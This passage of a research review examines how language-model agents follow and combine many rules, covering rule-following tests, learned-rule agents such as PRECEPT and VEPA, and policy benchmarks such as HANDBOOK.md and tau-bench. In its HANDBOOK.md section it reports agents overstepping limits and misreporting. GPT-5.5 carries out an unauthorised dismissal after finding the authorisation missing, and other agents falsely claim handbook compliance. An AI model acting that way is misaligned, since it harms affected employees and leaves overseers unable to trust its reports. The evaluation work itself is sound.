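Kutomanov designed a test that gives the model a meaningless list of words, along with rules such as "lake → stone", which means replacing every "lake" with "stone". Each rule affects only its own word, so any decline in accuracy as rules are added must come from the model and not from rules that compete for the same text.

GPT-4o mini, the only model tested, still got worse as rules were added. Kutomanov estimates that it could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. That is the success rate per rule. The chance of following every rule would be far lower, about 14% if each of 38 rules applied once and failures were independent.

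Besides the number of rules, the share of words that needed replacing and the length of the answer also affected accuracy. With eight rules and a text of only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, the model made about half of the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 different words, it made almost all of them correctly, even though the text was longer. When every word needed replacing, its capacity at the 95% standard was only 18 or 19 rules. Beyond a certain point in the answer, each doubling of a word's position divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14, enough to reduce a 95% success rate to 57%.

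Kutomanov cites a 2026 study by Eliav for strict success on longer lists. The study gave five models between 10 and 160 rules in different formats and places. By 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one rule, whatever the format. Whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message mattered at least as much as their format, but the better place differed between models. The result at 80 rules is compatible with accumulation alone, because a model that satisfied each rule 94% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in fewer than 1% of its responses.

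The tests can be sorted by the explanation that each supports best:

| Test | Most rules at once | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 10 | Accumulation and load in about equal parts for GPT-4o |
| Vasileva | 12 | Accumulation and load, with some clustering of failures |
| Anand and Chattaraj | 20 | Interference, plus load for GPT-5-mini |
| Kutomanov | 256 | Load, since the rules affect separate words |
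| Eliav | 160 | Any of the three |
| IFScale | 500 | Load or interference, since the words share one report |

The explanations are compatible, and a company's rules may well involve all of them. A developer can tell them apart for one pair of rules by testing each rule alone, both together, and each with an unrelated rule of similar difficulty. If adding the unrelated rule hurts performance as much, load is more likely the cause. If only the original pair fails, the two rules interfere with each other.

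### From writing exercises to an agent's rules

Nearly all of these rules are artificial, such as requiring a message's sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. Programs can easily count sentences or find forbidden letters, but they cannot easily judge whether a reply is accurate or a refund is fair. The artificial rules may be harder to follow than a company's real ones, because language models write text in tokens and are not well suited to exact counting. The declines show that success can fall as rules accumulate, but the number of rules at which it falls below half may be quite different for a real agent.

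Nearly all the rules also apply unconditionally. A shipping agent may have twenty rules, only two of which matter for a given order, and it first has to work out which conditions hold. The replacement rules are the closest to this, because each applies only where its word appears. But no two of them apply to the same word, so they test selection but not joint cases. None of these tests covers exceptions or rules that apply in sequence, and they involve priorities only where rules contradict each other.

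Rules that do not apply may still lower an agent's success rate. Vasileva describes work by Lv and colleagues (2026) in which success fell from 60% to 48% as instructions included more sub-tasks. They found that models also attended to inactive sub-tasks, and that directing attention to the active ones recovered 6 to 10 percentage points. A company might get some of the same benefit by showing its agent only the rules that an order could trigger, if it can reliably identify them in advance.

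An agent may also receive its rules at different times. Kutomanov reports on MMMT-IF, a test by Epstein and colleagues in which up to six requirements accumulate over a 20-turn conversation. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models satisfied by 22 percentage points on average. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the rules in the conversation, which a test that gives them in a single list does not measure.

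All the models in these tests are older than those of autumn 2026, and GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024. Results can change a lot between versions. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 fell below half at two rules and GPT-5.5 at seven. Part of that difference is because GPT-5.5 refused less often, so a higher threshold does not necessarily mean that a model has become better at combining rules.

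## Agents that store rules they have learned and combine them on new tasks

In the tests above, people wrote the rules and put all of them in the prompt, but some agents write their own. The agent attempts a task, finds out whether it succeeded and writes down a lesson, for example that the port authority refused the 9-day route for hazardous cargo. Before a later task, its software searches for relevant lessons and either adds them to the prompt or acts on them directly. The model's weights can stay the same, so one failure may be enough to learn a rule, and people can read and correct what the agent has learned. But a lesson from an order with one condition does not specify what to do when a second condition also holds.

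Two early systems of this kind are Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) and ExpeL (Zhao et al., 2023). In Reflexion, the model writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads its reflections before it tries again. ExpeL collects attempts at many tasks and has a model turn them into general rules for later tasks. Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, point out that rules in ordinary language help only if the model can interpret and apply them correctly. In both systems the model also has to combine the rules by itself, so the problems of long rule lists in a prompt apply to these agents too.

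### How PRECEPT picks a rule

PRECEPT, the agent with ranked rules that Shahmansoori published in March 2026, leaves less of this work to the model.

Each task comes with short codes for its conditions. PRECEPT's software sorts the codes alphabetically, joins them into a key, such as ASIA+FAST+SAFE, and looks for exactly that key in a table of stored solutions. If PRECEPT has solved the same combination before, it reuses the solution without using the model to interpret anything. This recall works as well with ten conditions as with two.

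If the key is missing, the software looks up a rule for each condition separately. Each of these rules belongs to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Condition codes |
|---|---|
| Safety (highest) | SAFE, SECURE, RISK, CANCEL, AUTH |
| Compliance | ASIA, EURO, INTL, HIPAA, AUDIT |
| Preferences (lowest) | FAST, ECON, BULK, SPEED, COST |

If one rule is in a higher tier than all the others, PRECEPT can use its stored solution and ignore the rest. If several rules share the highest tier, PRECEPT prompts the language model with the competing rules to get a solution. If that fails, it uses the rule it found first. Once a solution works, PRECEPT stores it as a rule so it can recall that combination next time.

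The logistics version of the test for new combinations uses eight codes: SAFE, ASIA, EURO, AMER, INTL, FAST, ECON and BULK. Shahmansoori's list of tiers leaves out AMER, so the counts here assume it ranks with the other regions. The eight codes form 247 combinations of two or more. A single rule ranks highest in 155 of them, and the other 92 end in a tie. The 127 combinations that include SAFE all get the same answer. When PRECEPT applies the highest rule directly, it can only return one of the eight answers it learned for single conditions.

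### What the coverage theorem assumes

Shahmansoori's Theorem 3.1, that N learned rules can cover up to 2^N − 1 combinations, is about candidate coverage, as explained earlier. The proof notes that the software has a procedure for every combination, because it either applies the highest rule or asks the model. For the answers to be correct as well, four assumptions have to hold:

- The agent has learned a correct rule for every single condition.
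- Every task arrives with the right condition codes.
- The tiers match the real priorities of the domain.
- The language model finds the right answer whenever there is a tie.

The theorem assumes the rules have been learned, but training does not always produce them. In another experiment, Shahmansoori found that PRECEPT had occasionally stored wrong rules because several training tasks were running at once. The designers supply the condition codes, so PRECEPT never has to work out that "drums of solvent" means hazardous cargo.

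The designers also supply the tiers. Without them, an agent would have to learn from joint cases which rule takes precedence. Even if it could choose the most informative pairs, it might need 16 of them to fully rank eight rules, which is still far fewer than 247.

Under the assumption about ties, the model still has to solve the original problem. In the logistics example, the assumption applies to 92 of the 247 combinations, more than a third. Some of these may never occur, since few shipments are bound for both Asia and Europe, but others are ordinary conflicts, such as an order that should be both fast and cheap.

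The theorem also relies on a less obvious assumption, that the right answer to a joint case is always the answer of one of its rules. Given this and the other four assumptions, correctness follows almost immediately. The theorem therefore describes a kind of policy that is easy to extend to new combinations, one in which eight rules and a ranking determine all 255 answers. It provides no evidence that any particular company's policy is of that kind.

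### Stored answers and stored constraints

If the shipping company wants every applicable rule to hold, its policy is not of that kind. As shown earlier, following only the highest rule gives the 26-day route for an order with all three conditions, but the right answer is 18 days. Changing the tiers would not help, because none of the stored answers for the single conditions (26, 20 and 9 days) is 18 days.

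Prompting the model might not help either. If the prompt contains only the three stored solutions, it shows which routes worked but not which feature made each one acceptable. Finding the 18-day route would require knowing that the 26-day route was acceptable because it includes a certified port, and the 20-day route because it goes through the hub.

Failures can be easier to combine. Suppose the agent has learned that hazardous cargo cannot take the 9-day or 12-day route, and that Asia-bound cargo cannot take the 9-day, 14-day or 26-day route. For an order with both conditions, it can exclude every route on either list. This leaves the 18-day and 20-day routes, and the agent can choose between them by urgency. PRECEPT keeps lists of failed options and by default never retries them, but it keeps a separate list for each key, so it does not add failures recorded under SAFE alone to the list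 for ASIA+FAST+SAFE.

Merging the lists is safe only if an extra condition never makes a forbidden route acceptable. For example, if urgent cargo for Asia may skip the hub, the merged list wrongly excludes the 14-day route for hazardous urgent cargo to Asia. So an agent can use stored prohibitions to satisfy several conditions at once without having seen examples of them together, but it must handle exceptions separately.

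Picking the highest rule is right for some policies. Suppose each rule names one port and a shipment can use only one. If the safety rule names Hamburg and the Asia rule names Singapore, no port satisfies both, and somebody has to decide which rule takes precedence. In the logistics tasks in Shahmansoori's experiments, the agent likewise has to choose one of four ports.

### PRECEPT on new pairs and triples

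In Experiment 2, Shahmansoori trained agents on single conditions and tested them on combinations. Each of the two domains, logistics and software integration, had eight conditions, with three training tasks per condition. Each test had ten tasks with either two or three conditions, and Shahmansoori ran everything with ten different random seeds. All agents used GPT-4o-mini. The comparison agents were versions of Reflexion and ExpeL modified to have better search and to filter by condition. The table shows how often each agent's first answer was right, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

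| Test | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, pairs | 100% ± 0 | 57.3% ± 11.6 | 47.7% ± 14.6 |
| Logistics, triples | 78.0% ± 9.4 | 43.0% ± 13.9 | 40.0% ± 10.1 |
| Integration, pairs | 41.7% ± 33.4 | 18.1% ± 16.4 | 11.2% ± 11.2 |
| Integration, triples | 49.0% ± 25.7 | 17.0% ± 11.5 | 25.0% ± 21.6 |
| Average | 67.2% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

PRECEPT did best in every test, and on logistics it was far above the 25% that an agent would get by choosing a port at random. On integration the chance rate is less clear, because only two of the 15 options are ever correct for tasks with several conditions. An agent guessing among all 15 would succeed 7% of the time, but one that knew the two possible answers and guessed between them would succeed half the time, about as often as PRECEPT did. PRECEPT's confidence intervals on integration are also wide, from 8% to 75% for pairs.

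The significance of the logistics result depends on how Shahmansoori set the right answer for each combination, which neither the main text nor the appendices explain. The answers must have been related to the single rules, because otherwise PRECEPT would have scored about 25% on pairs instead of 100%. The simplest explanation is that they came from the same tiers that PRECEPT uses. If so, the agent had the method of combining the rules as well as the rules themselves, and a short program that looks up and sorts the rules would have answered every case without a tie correctly.

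The scores of the other two agents fit this explanation. Shahmansoori's description of them does not mention the tiers. Agents that had learned every rule but had to guess which one wins would get 50% of pairs and 33% of triples right if the rules in a combination always named different ports. With eight rules and only four ports, some rules must name the same port, which would raise these figures to at most about 63% and 50% if ports were assigned at random. The two agents scored 48–57% on pairs and 40–43% on triples, close to these ranges. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of knowing the ranking more than any difference in the ability to combine rules. Adding the ranking to the other agents' prompts would be an easy test of this.

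Ties make these scores harder to interpret. If the tests drew combinations evenly, about a third of the pairs and 41% of the triples would have been ties. PRECEPT got every pair right, so the tests may have contained few tied pairs, or more than one answer may have counted as right. If 41% of the triples were ties and PRECEPT made no mistakes when one rule was highest, its score of 78% on triples means the model got a little under half of the ties right.

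PRECEPT may have scored low on integration because it had not learned all the single rules or because it failed to combine them. Shahmansoori doesn't report first-try success on single conditions in this experiment, so nobody can calculate a composition gap. Even with four retries, PRECEPT completed only 53% of pairs and 58% of triples, which is some reason to suspect that it had not learned all the single rules. On logistics, all three agents completed at least 93% of tasks with retries, but this shows very little about what they learned, because five attempts are enough to try all four ports.

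The reporting also has a small discrepancy. Averages over ten runs of ten tasks each should be whole percentages, but several are not, so some runs must have counted a different number of tasks.

Pairs and triples make up 84 of the 247 combinations. The experiment did not test the other 163, which contain four to eight conditions. If the tiers determine the answers, PRECEPT should handle larger combinations just as well whenever one rule ranks highest. If they don't, the results on pairs and triples offer little guidance on larger combinations.

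### Joint cases that an agent can only remember

Most of PRECEPT's other experiments test something different, because the answer to each combination of conditions is arbitrary, like the insurer's clause for hazardous urgent cargo to Asia. Shahmansoori assigned these answers with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. For example, three combinations might share the condition R-482, while two of them require the port of Ningbo and the third requires Hamburg.

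An agent can solve such tasks reliably only by remembering the exact combination, and PRECEPT's table of keys is well suited to this. In Experiment 3, each combination had five conditions and appeared three times in training. PRECEPT's first answer was right 100% of the time on integration and 92.5% on logistics, compared with 38% and 60% for Reflexion and 48% and 72.5% for ExpeL. These results show good recall of combinations the agents had already seen, and the largest of the three domains had only 17 combinations. Shahmansoori's conclusion that PRECEPT's advantage grows with the number of conditions is therefore about recall and does not support the claim about new combinations.

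The comparison does reveal a weakness of lessons in ordinary language, which is that the model can still choose a familiar answer over the right one. In the integration tasks, the right answer is often an unusual variant of a well-known name, such as "salesforce-backup". Reflexion sometimes chose "salesforce" on all five attempts. ExpeL identified the right variant in its written reasoning but gave the familiar name as its final answer. The models in atomic chess made a similar error when they rejected a move in their reasoning and then played it. PRECEPT avoids this when it finds an exact match, because it uses the stored answer without relying on the model's judgement.

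The 94.4% error rate mentioned earlier for agents that reinterpret written notes was predicted by an independence model, not measured, and the paper's results suggest that the model is too pessimistic for some agents. It predicts that an agent will match all of five conditions 24% of the time, and lucky guesses among four ports raise expected success to about 43%. In Experiment 1, however, ExpeL was right first time on 90% of logistics tasks with five conditions, and its difference from PRECEPT was not statistically significant. Shahmansoori's error rate of zero for PRECEPT also excludes mistakes in identifying the conditions.

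Remembering whole combinations also causes failures when the rules change. Experiment 7 changed the hash function after training, which made most of the stored answers wrong. On the first encounter with each logistics task, PRECEPT succeeded 28% of the time, less than Reflexion (40%) and ExpeL (36%), because it kept using its old answers. It deletes a stored solution after two consecutive failures, and by the fourth encounter it had recovered to 83%, compared with 44% for Reflexion and 77% for ExpeL. The intervals were wide, about 30 points either way for PRECEPT.

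But PRECEPT counts failures separately for each key. Suppose a company has eight conditions and changes its rule for hazardous cargo, which occurs in 128 of the 255 combinations. An agent that had stored an answer for each combination might have to fail up to 256 times before it had deleted all 128 affected answers. An agent that worked out each answer from single rules would need to replace only one rule. The number of stored combinations is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned, since each one is another entry to correct later.

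### Learning the wrong rule from one failure

An agent that combines learned rules needs each rule to be right, but a single failure often has several possible explanations. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games whose rules they had to discover by playing. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. It had treated the failure of one combination as a rule about the individual ingredients. Such a mistake can last, because an agent that avoids those combinations gets no evidence that its rule is wrong.

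This agent used EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each game. Li and colleagues compared it with other ways of keeping experience, including one that puts the full record of earlier games into the prompt. The table shows average scores across games, on a common scale.

| Method | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier games | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | 48.2 |
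| Reflexion | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | 51.3 |

Li and colleagues argue that complete records can help an agent learn better than extracted rules, because the agent can return to the evidence when a conclusion proves wrong. With Kimi K3, complete records were best or tied for best on all four measures. But with Claude Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion had higher average and peak scores, so the advantage seems to depend on the model. A company could keep both, using short rules for everyday decisions and the full records to check them.

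Having the right rule was not always enough either. In another game, an agent learned how to assign guests to safe rooms and followed the rule for each guest, but it did not plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. A shipping agent could make the same mistake by giving the last place on a certified route to an order that had other options.

In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) propose a stricter way to draw a rule from a failure. When an action has an unexpected result, their agent searches its memory for a case in which the same action went as expected. It then lists the facts that were true in the failed case but not in the successful one. If the list contains exactly one fact, the agent takes it as the cause. Otherwise, it learns nothing. For example, if walking to a coin is harmless except when there is a fire beside the coin, the agent concludes that fire causes damage.

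The agent generalises this into a logical rule, such as "if X is harmful, X causes damage". When the language model later proposes a plan, a neural theorem prover checks it for bad consequences. The prover is a network that scores how well the stored rules support a conclusion, and it can combine rules in sequence. If the agent has also stored that acid is harmful, the two entries are enough for the prover to reject a plan that involves touching acid, even if the agent has never touched acid. Shahid and Rothe report that the agent performed better than agents that relied on a language model alone.

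Looking for a single difference works for atomic rules, but it can produce wrong rules when conditions interact. Suppose the 14-day route is fine for hazardous cargo and for urgent cargo, but the insurer refuses it when cargo is both. If the agent compares the refused order with a successful urgent one, the only difference is that the cargo is hazardous, so it concludes that hazardous cargo can never take that route. If it compares the refused order with a successful hazardous one, it concludes the same about urgent cargo. Both rules are too broad and would make the agent reject orders it had previously handled correctly.

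Exceptions cause the opposite problem. Suppose the company rejects a route that skips the hub for ordinary cargo to Asia but accepts it for urgent cargo. The agent looks for conditions that the rejected order has and the accepted one lacks. There are none, so it learns nothing from the comparison. To learn the exception, it would also have to look for conditions that the rejected order lacks, and test a suspected cause in more than one setting.

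### Revising rules without breaking others

An agent's early rules are often wrong, so it needs a way to revise them, but a change that fixes one case can break another. Ye and Yu's system, JERP, revises its rules continually while reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. After each group of attempts, a language model compares the attempts with earlier successes and can add, edit, merge or rescore rules. The highest-scoring rules go into the prompt for the next attempt.

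On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, JERP succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the same kind of reinforcement learning without stored rules and 21.8% for Reflexion. The rules helped with some longer tasks, such as finding and placing two objects (42.5% against 33.9%), but JERP did worse on picking up and placing one object (72.2% against 78.5%). The agent improved more slowly when Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules after the start of training, which suggests that rules written for an early version of an agent become less useful as the agent changes.

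These results give little evidence about how rules combine. JERP keeps a separate set of rules for each task and selects them by score, without checking whether their conditions hold, so the model has to work out what the selected rules require together. JERP also doesn't test whether a merged rule still does what the rules it replaced did.

*Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores pieces of program code instead of sentences. For example, it might merge separate functions for logging in to a phone and to a payment service into one for logging in to any app. Before it accepts the new function, it reruns the earlier tasks to check that they still succeed. The agent completed 97.8% of tasks in a hard set from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and the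 set included apps that were absent from training. This is strong evidence that agents can reuse tested parts in new programs. But the score is not comparable with success on a first attempt, because the agent could revise each program up to three times after seeing whether it had reached the goal. A shipping agent usually can't revise its work this way, because it can't book a route just to find out whether it is right.

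VEPA (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail, software that allows or refuses an agent's actions before they happen. Each rule gives a condition and says whether to allow or refuse actions that meet it. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to someone outside the organisation. When feedback shows that a decision was wrong, a language model proposes a change to the rules, and an ordinary program checks the change in two ways.

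One check replays cases that the old rules decided correctly and counts how many the new rules get wrong. This would catch the overly broad rule about hazardous cargo on the 14-day route if the records include a hazardous order that succeeded on that route. VEPA weighs such losses against the failures that a change repairs, so it can still lose some correct decisions. It also lets a new rule affect decisions only after enough cases have supported it, so a rule based on one failed gem would have no effect at first. If later feedback contradicts a rule, VEPA stops it from affecting decisions.

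The other check looks for conflicts. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible action meets the conditions of both. Suppose one rule allows the 9-day route for urgent cargo and another refuses hazardous cargo on any route without a certified port. These rules conflict, and the program can produce a hazardous urgent order on the 9-day route as an example, even if no such order has ever arrived. VEPA rejects any set of rules with a conflict, so the model has to narrow one of the conflicting rules, perhaps by allowing the 9-day route only for urgent cargo that is not hazardous.

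In VEPA, all the rules that apply to a joint case therefore give the same decision and need no ranking. The program can guarantee this even for combinations that have never occurred, because the conditions use a fixed list of fields and values. However, a language model usually has to translate each action into those fields first, and it can make mistakes. The rules may also agree on the wrong decision, which the check cannot detect. Either refusing or allowing the 9-day route would remove the conflict over hazardous urgent cargo, and only the company can say which it wants.

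VEPA's rules also give no decision on actions that no active rule covers. Nguyen and colleagues report that VEPA had the best F1 score (which counts both missed risks and false alarms) on three sets of safety and security tests, but that score is for the actions its active rules cover. A company would also need to know how many of its agent's actions fall outside the rules, and how many of those involve a combination of conditions that nobody has considered.

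## Agents working under long written policies

Companies often give an agent a policy document and a job, such as handling the day's email, and leave it to work out which rules apply. One job can involve conditions, exceptions and priorities, as well as dozens of actions in different programs. Testing agents on such jobs is closer to real use than testing them on lists of formatting rules, but the results are harder to interpret because an agent can fail for many reasons unrelated to combining rules.

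### HANDBOOK.md

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 tasks at ten fictional organisations, in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task comes with files, simulated services such as email and a calendar, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages that experts adapted from real policies. The request is short, such as to handle today's unread emails according to the handbook. Agents make about 30 tool calls per task, each a single action such as opening a file or sending a message.

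Rules in one section depend on rules in others. For example, a procedure may need an approval from a person named in a second section, a template from a third and a deadline from a fourth. Panavas and colleagues changed details such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a laboratory result stays valid, so no two tasks use the same version of a handbook. An agent that relies on a remembered policy will therefore get some of these details wrong, although it may have seen similar procedures in training.

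After each attempt, a program checks the files and services against the task's criteria. Each task has between 3 and 27 criteria, for a total of 824 across all tasks. About 72% of them require that something happened, and the rest require that something did not happen. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each configuration (a model with a particular reasoning setting) attempts every task four times.

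Surge AI, which built the benchmark, released it in June 2026, when the best model passed 21.9% of attempts. The paper uses results from July, which cover thirty configurations and include newer models. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 36.2% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting and 34.2% at its default setting. No other configuration exceeded 25%, and the best from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 23.5%. Models released since July may do better.

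Small differences between these scores mean little. The two Claude Fable 5 scores differ by five attempts out of 260, which is weak evidence that more reasoning helped. With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scored the same and GLM 5.2 scored lower.

A score of 36.2% is also compatible with the agent following most of the handbook. If failures were independent and every task had the average of 12.7 criteria, it would correspond to about 92% success per criterion. Panavas and colleagues also report how often models missed at most one criterion. The last column below shows the rate expected under the same assumptions.

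| Model | All criteria met | At most one missed | At most one missed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | 21.9% | about 46% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default setting | 18.9% | about 41% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | 57% |

The measured figures are lower, so failures cluster in certain tasks, especially for GPT-5.5, perhaps because some tasks are much harder than others or because one wrong decision breaks several criteria at once. When an agent misses only one criterion, it can be the most important one. Panavas and colleagues note that it is often a control, such as a required approval.

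### A dismissal without authorisation

One task shows how a single decision can spoil a whole job. The agent, a human resources assistant at the fictional Crestwood University, has to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Under the request, it must also immediately complete any action that has to happen "within X days". In one email, the Vice President of Administration orders the immediate dismissal of an employee.

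Three instructions bear on this email:

- the handbook's procedure for employees who leave;
- a clause that forbids starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorisation from the HR Director or the Employee Relations Specialist;
- the user's request to complete actions with a deadline now.

Under the authorisation clause, the procedure applies only once one of the two named people has authorised the dismissal. The agent should then carry it out without delaying the steps that have deadlines. Until then, no step is due, so the request for speed is irrelevant. The Vice President is not one of the two, and neither of them had authorised the dismissal, so the agent should have held it and referred it to someone with authority.

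GPT-5.5 carried out the full dismissal in all three attempts that Surge AI describes. It filed a ticket, had the employee's access revoked, requested final pay, updated the staff records and announced the departure to colleagues. In one attempt, at a high reasoning setting, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

In that attempt, GPT-5.5 had found the clause, identified the evidence it required and established that the evidence was missing. It is unclear why the model continued. It may have followed the order because it sounded official, or it may have prioritised the request for speed over the authorisation clause. Its final report described the dismissal as a set of required "within X days" actions, which fits the second explanation, but such reports are unreliable. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by removing the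 request for speed in one version of the task and replacing the order with a neutral note in another.

Always preferring the handbook to an email would fail in another task at the same university, where the agent has to schedule exit interviews. The handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and the user says that this email takes priority. The agent also has to account for employees' replies about when they are free, a ban on meetings today or tomorrow, and 283 existing calendar events. Following only one of these sources gives the wrong schedule. To pass, the agent has to add exactly three interviews at the right times and leave everything else unchanged.

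### The τ-bench family

τ-bench, introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2024, has agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes its policies as covering matters such as when customers can cancel orders, how they can pay and how much baggage they can take. The policy for each business is only three to five pages long, by Surge AI's count, and applies to every task in that business. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company where customers have to perform some steps themselves. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks of τ²-bench into those where the agent must refuse a request that breaks the policy and those where it must act correctly.

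Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, reports that by spring 2026 the best text-based agents (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) completed about 85% of tasks at the first attempt. Policy length is only one possible explanation for the difference from HANDBOOK.md, which also has different kinds of work and its own grading criteria. In addition, τ-bench has reused the same few policies since 2024, so models may have learned them.

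τ-Knowledge, a newer part of the benchmark, requires agents to find what they need in a large collection of internal company documents. Barres (2026), one of the developers of τ²-bench, reports that the best first-attempt score rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% by mid-May. The low scores suggest that agents have serious difficulty finding the rules, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

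Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the policy. *τ-Voice* has agents complete such tasks by speaking with customers. GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31–51% even with clear audio. Harder rules cannot explain this difference, though some of it may come from the voice agents using other models rather than from the medium.

The τ-bench family also popularised pass^k, a measure of reliability. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, whereas pass@k requires only one success. The benchmark's score is the average pass^k over tasks.

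CAR-bench, a separate test of in-car assistants, reports both single-attempt success and success on all three attempts. The last column below shows what the rate of success on all three attempts would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 31% |
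| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 27% |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column, so most of their failures must recur on the same tasks. This is useful to a company, because it can find and study failures that recur. An agent would produce this pattern if it always got a joint case wrong, but also if it never understood one of the rules. One attempt per task is not enough, since GPT-5.2 has the highest score on single attempts and the lowest on all three attempts.

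### Policies with adjustable complexity

Office and customer-service tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which rules cause trouble. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the artificial policies described earlier, in which they can vary the depth of the nested conditions and the number of values each task requires.

The earlier results for Qwen3-32B with the policy in its prompt were for five values per task, and the table adds results for other numbers of values. The figures in brackets are the accuracy on each value that would produce these results if errors were independent.

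| Values per task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% (94%) | 79% (92%) | 68% (88%) |
| 5 | 82% (96%) | 62% (91%) | 53% (88%) |
| 8 | 75% (96%) | 47% (91%) | 42% (90%) |
| 12 | 71% (97%) | 25% (89%) | 11% (83%) |

Success per value changes little down each column, except in the last row at depth three. Tasks with more values therefore fail more often mainly because there are more chances for an error. Success per value falls across each row, so deeper nesting makes each value harder to get right. With twelve values, a drop in success per value from 97% to 83% reduces strict success from 71% to 11%.

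By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at depth three fell from 64% with three values to 6% with five. A constant success rate per value would have given about 48% with five. The policy also defines more types of task as the number of values rises, so the longer document may have caused extra errors. Both models are now old, and their exact scores matter less than the method, which separates the number of decisions from the depth of each.

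### Why agents fail under a policy

An agent may fail a policy task because it doesn't find a rule, misreads it, loses track of it during a long job, follows a request that conflicts with it, or combines it wrongly with other rules. The table lists evidence for each cause and a change to the test that would help identify that cause.

| Cause | Evidence | Change that would test for it |
|---|---|---|
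| Not finding the rule | Low scores when agents must search company documents | Supply only the relevant clauses |
| Misreading it | Possibly the errors in deeply nested policies | Ask about each clause separately |
| Losing it during the job | Panavas and colleagues' reading of failed attempts | Repeat the clause just before the decision |
| Yielding to a request | The dismissal ordered by the Vice President | Give the same facts without the order |
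| Combining rules wrongly | Possibly the dismissal or the nested policies | Test the whole task only after the agent passes each part |

Panavas and colleagues read failed attempts and found four common patterns: the agent obeys a request that the handbook does not permit, ignores the result of a check, skips a check, or claims in its final report that it complied. These patterns describe what the agent did, and different causes can produce the same one. The paper doesn't report how many failures fit each pattern, so readers can't tell from it which is most common.

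In one finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000, but the only approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the item needed approval, found the approval message and looked up who had posted it. Then, in its reasoning, it confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item. Surge AI counts this under two patterns, ignoring a check and losing information during a long job. The agent still had the rule but was wrong about who had given the approval, so this was probably not a failure to combine rules.

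In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash did not establish how old a patient's laboratory result was. The handbook forbids submitting a request to an insurer if the result is more than six months old. This result was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. The agent submitted the request without opening the file and reported that it had followed the handbook strictly. It may have known the rule, but like the shipping agent that does not recognise "drums of solvent" as hazardous, it could not apply the rule correctly because it had not checked whether the condition held.

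In the failed attempts that Panavas and colleagues examined, agents found the handbook, quoted from it and cited the sections they claimed to have followed, so failure to find it does not seem to be the main problem. Panavas and colleagues conclude that the handbook acts as one more source of information, whose influence fades as the job continues. That is plausible, but they did not vary the time between the agent reading a rule and making a decision.

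Giving the agent only the relevant clauses would be a more direct test. If success rose sharply, the problem would lie in finding the rules or keeping track of them in a long document. If success stayed low even though the agent could apply each clause separately, trouble combining the clauses would be a better explanation. Panavas and colleagues report no such experiment. Their tasks reset to the same starting state and a program grades them, so other researchers could run one fairly easily.

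As they stand, HANDBOOK.md and τ-bench cannot distinguish errors in combining rules from other errors, because neither tests the agent on each rule of a task separately. Liu and colleagues' artificial policies come closest. Their tasks involve a single text request and no unauthorised orders, and rule depth can vary while the number of values stays fixed. Even there, an agent that misreads one condition will give the same wrong answer as one that reads every condition correctly but follows the wrong branch. Researchers could calculate a composition gap by also asking the agent about each condition separately.

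*SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, builds 397 cases with 3,422 subtasks from 23 real business procedures. If each subtask requires only one rule, success on the subtasks would also provide the comparison that HANDBOOK.md lacks.

### Blocking forbidden actions in code

A guardrail such as VEPA can stop a forbidden tool call before it runs, so a company doesn't have to rely on the model to enforce every rule. In the pharmacy task, a few lines of code could have compared the two dates and blocked the submission. Panavas and colleagues recommend, but do not test, such checks for the most important rules.

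*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 tasks in which they must answer questions with the help of tools while following constraints, including a limit on the number of tool calls, a requirement to call one tool before another, and a required answer format. On average, each task has seven of the twelve types of constraint. Ye and colleagues designed the constraints around a known solution and had people check them for conflicts, so it should be possible to satisfy them all.

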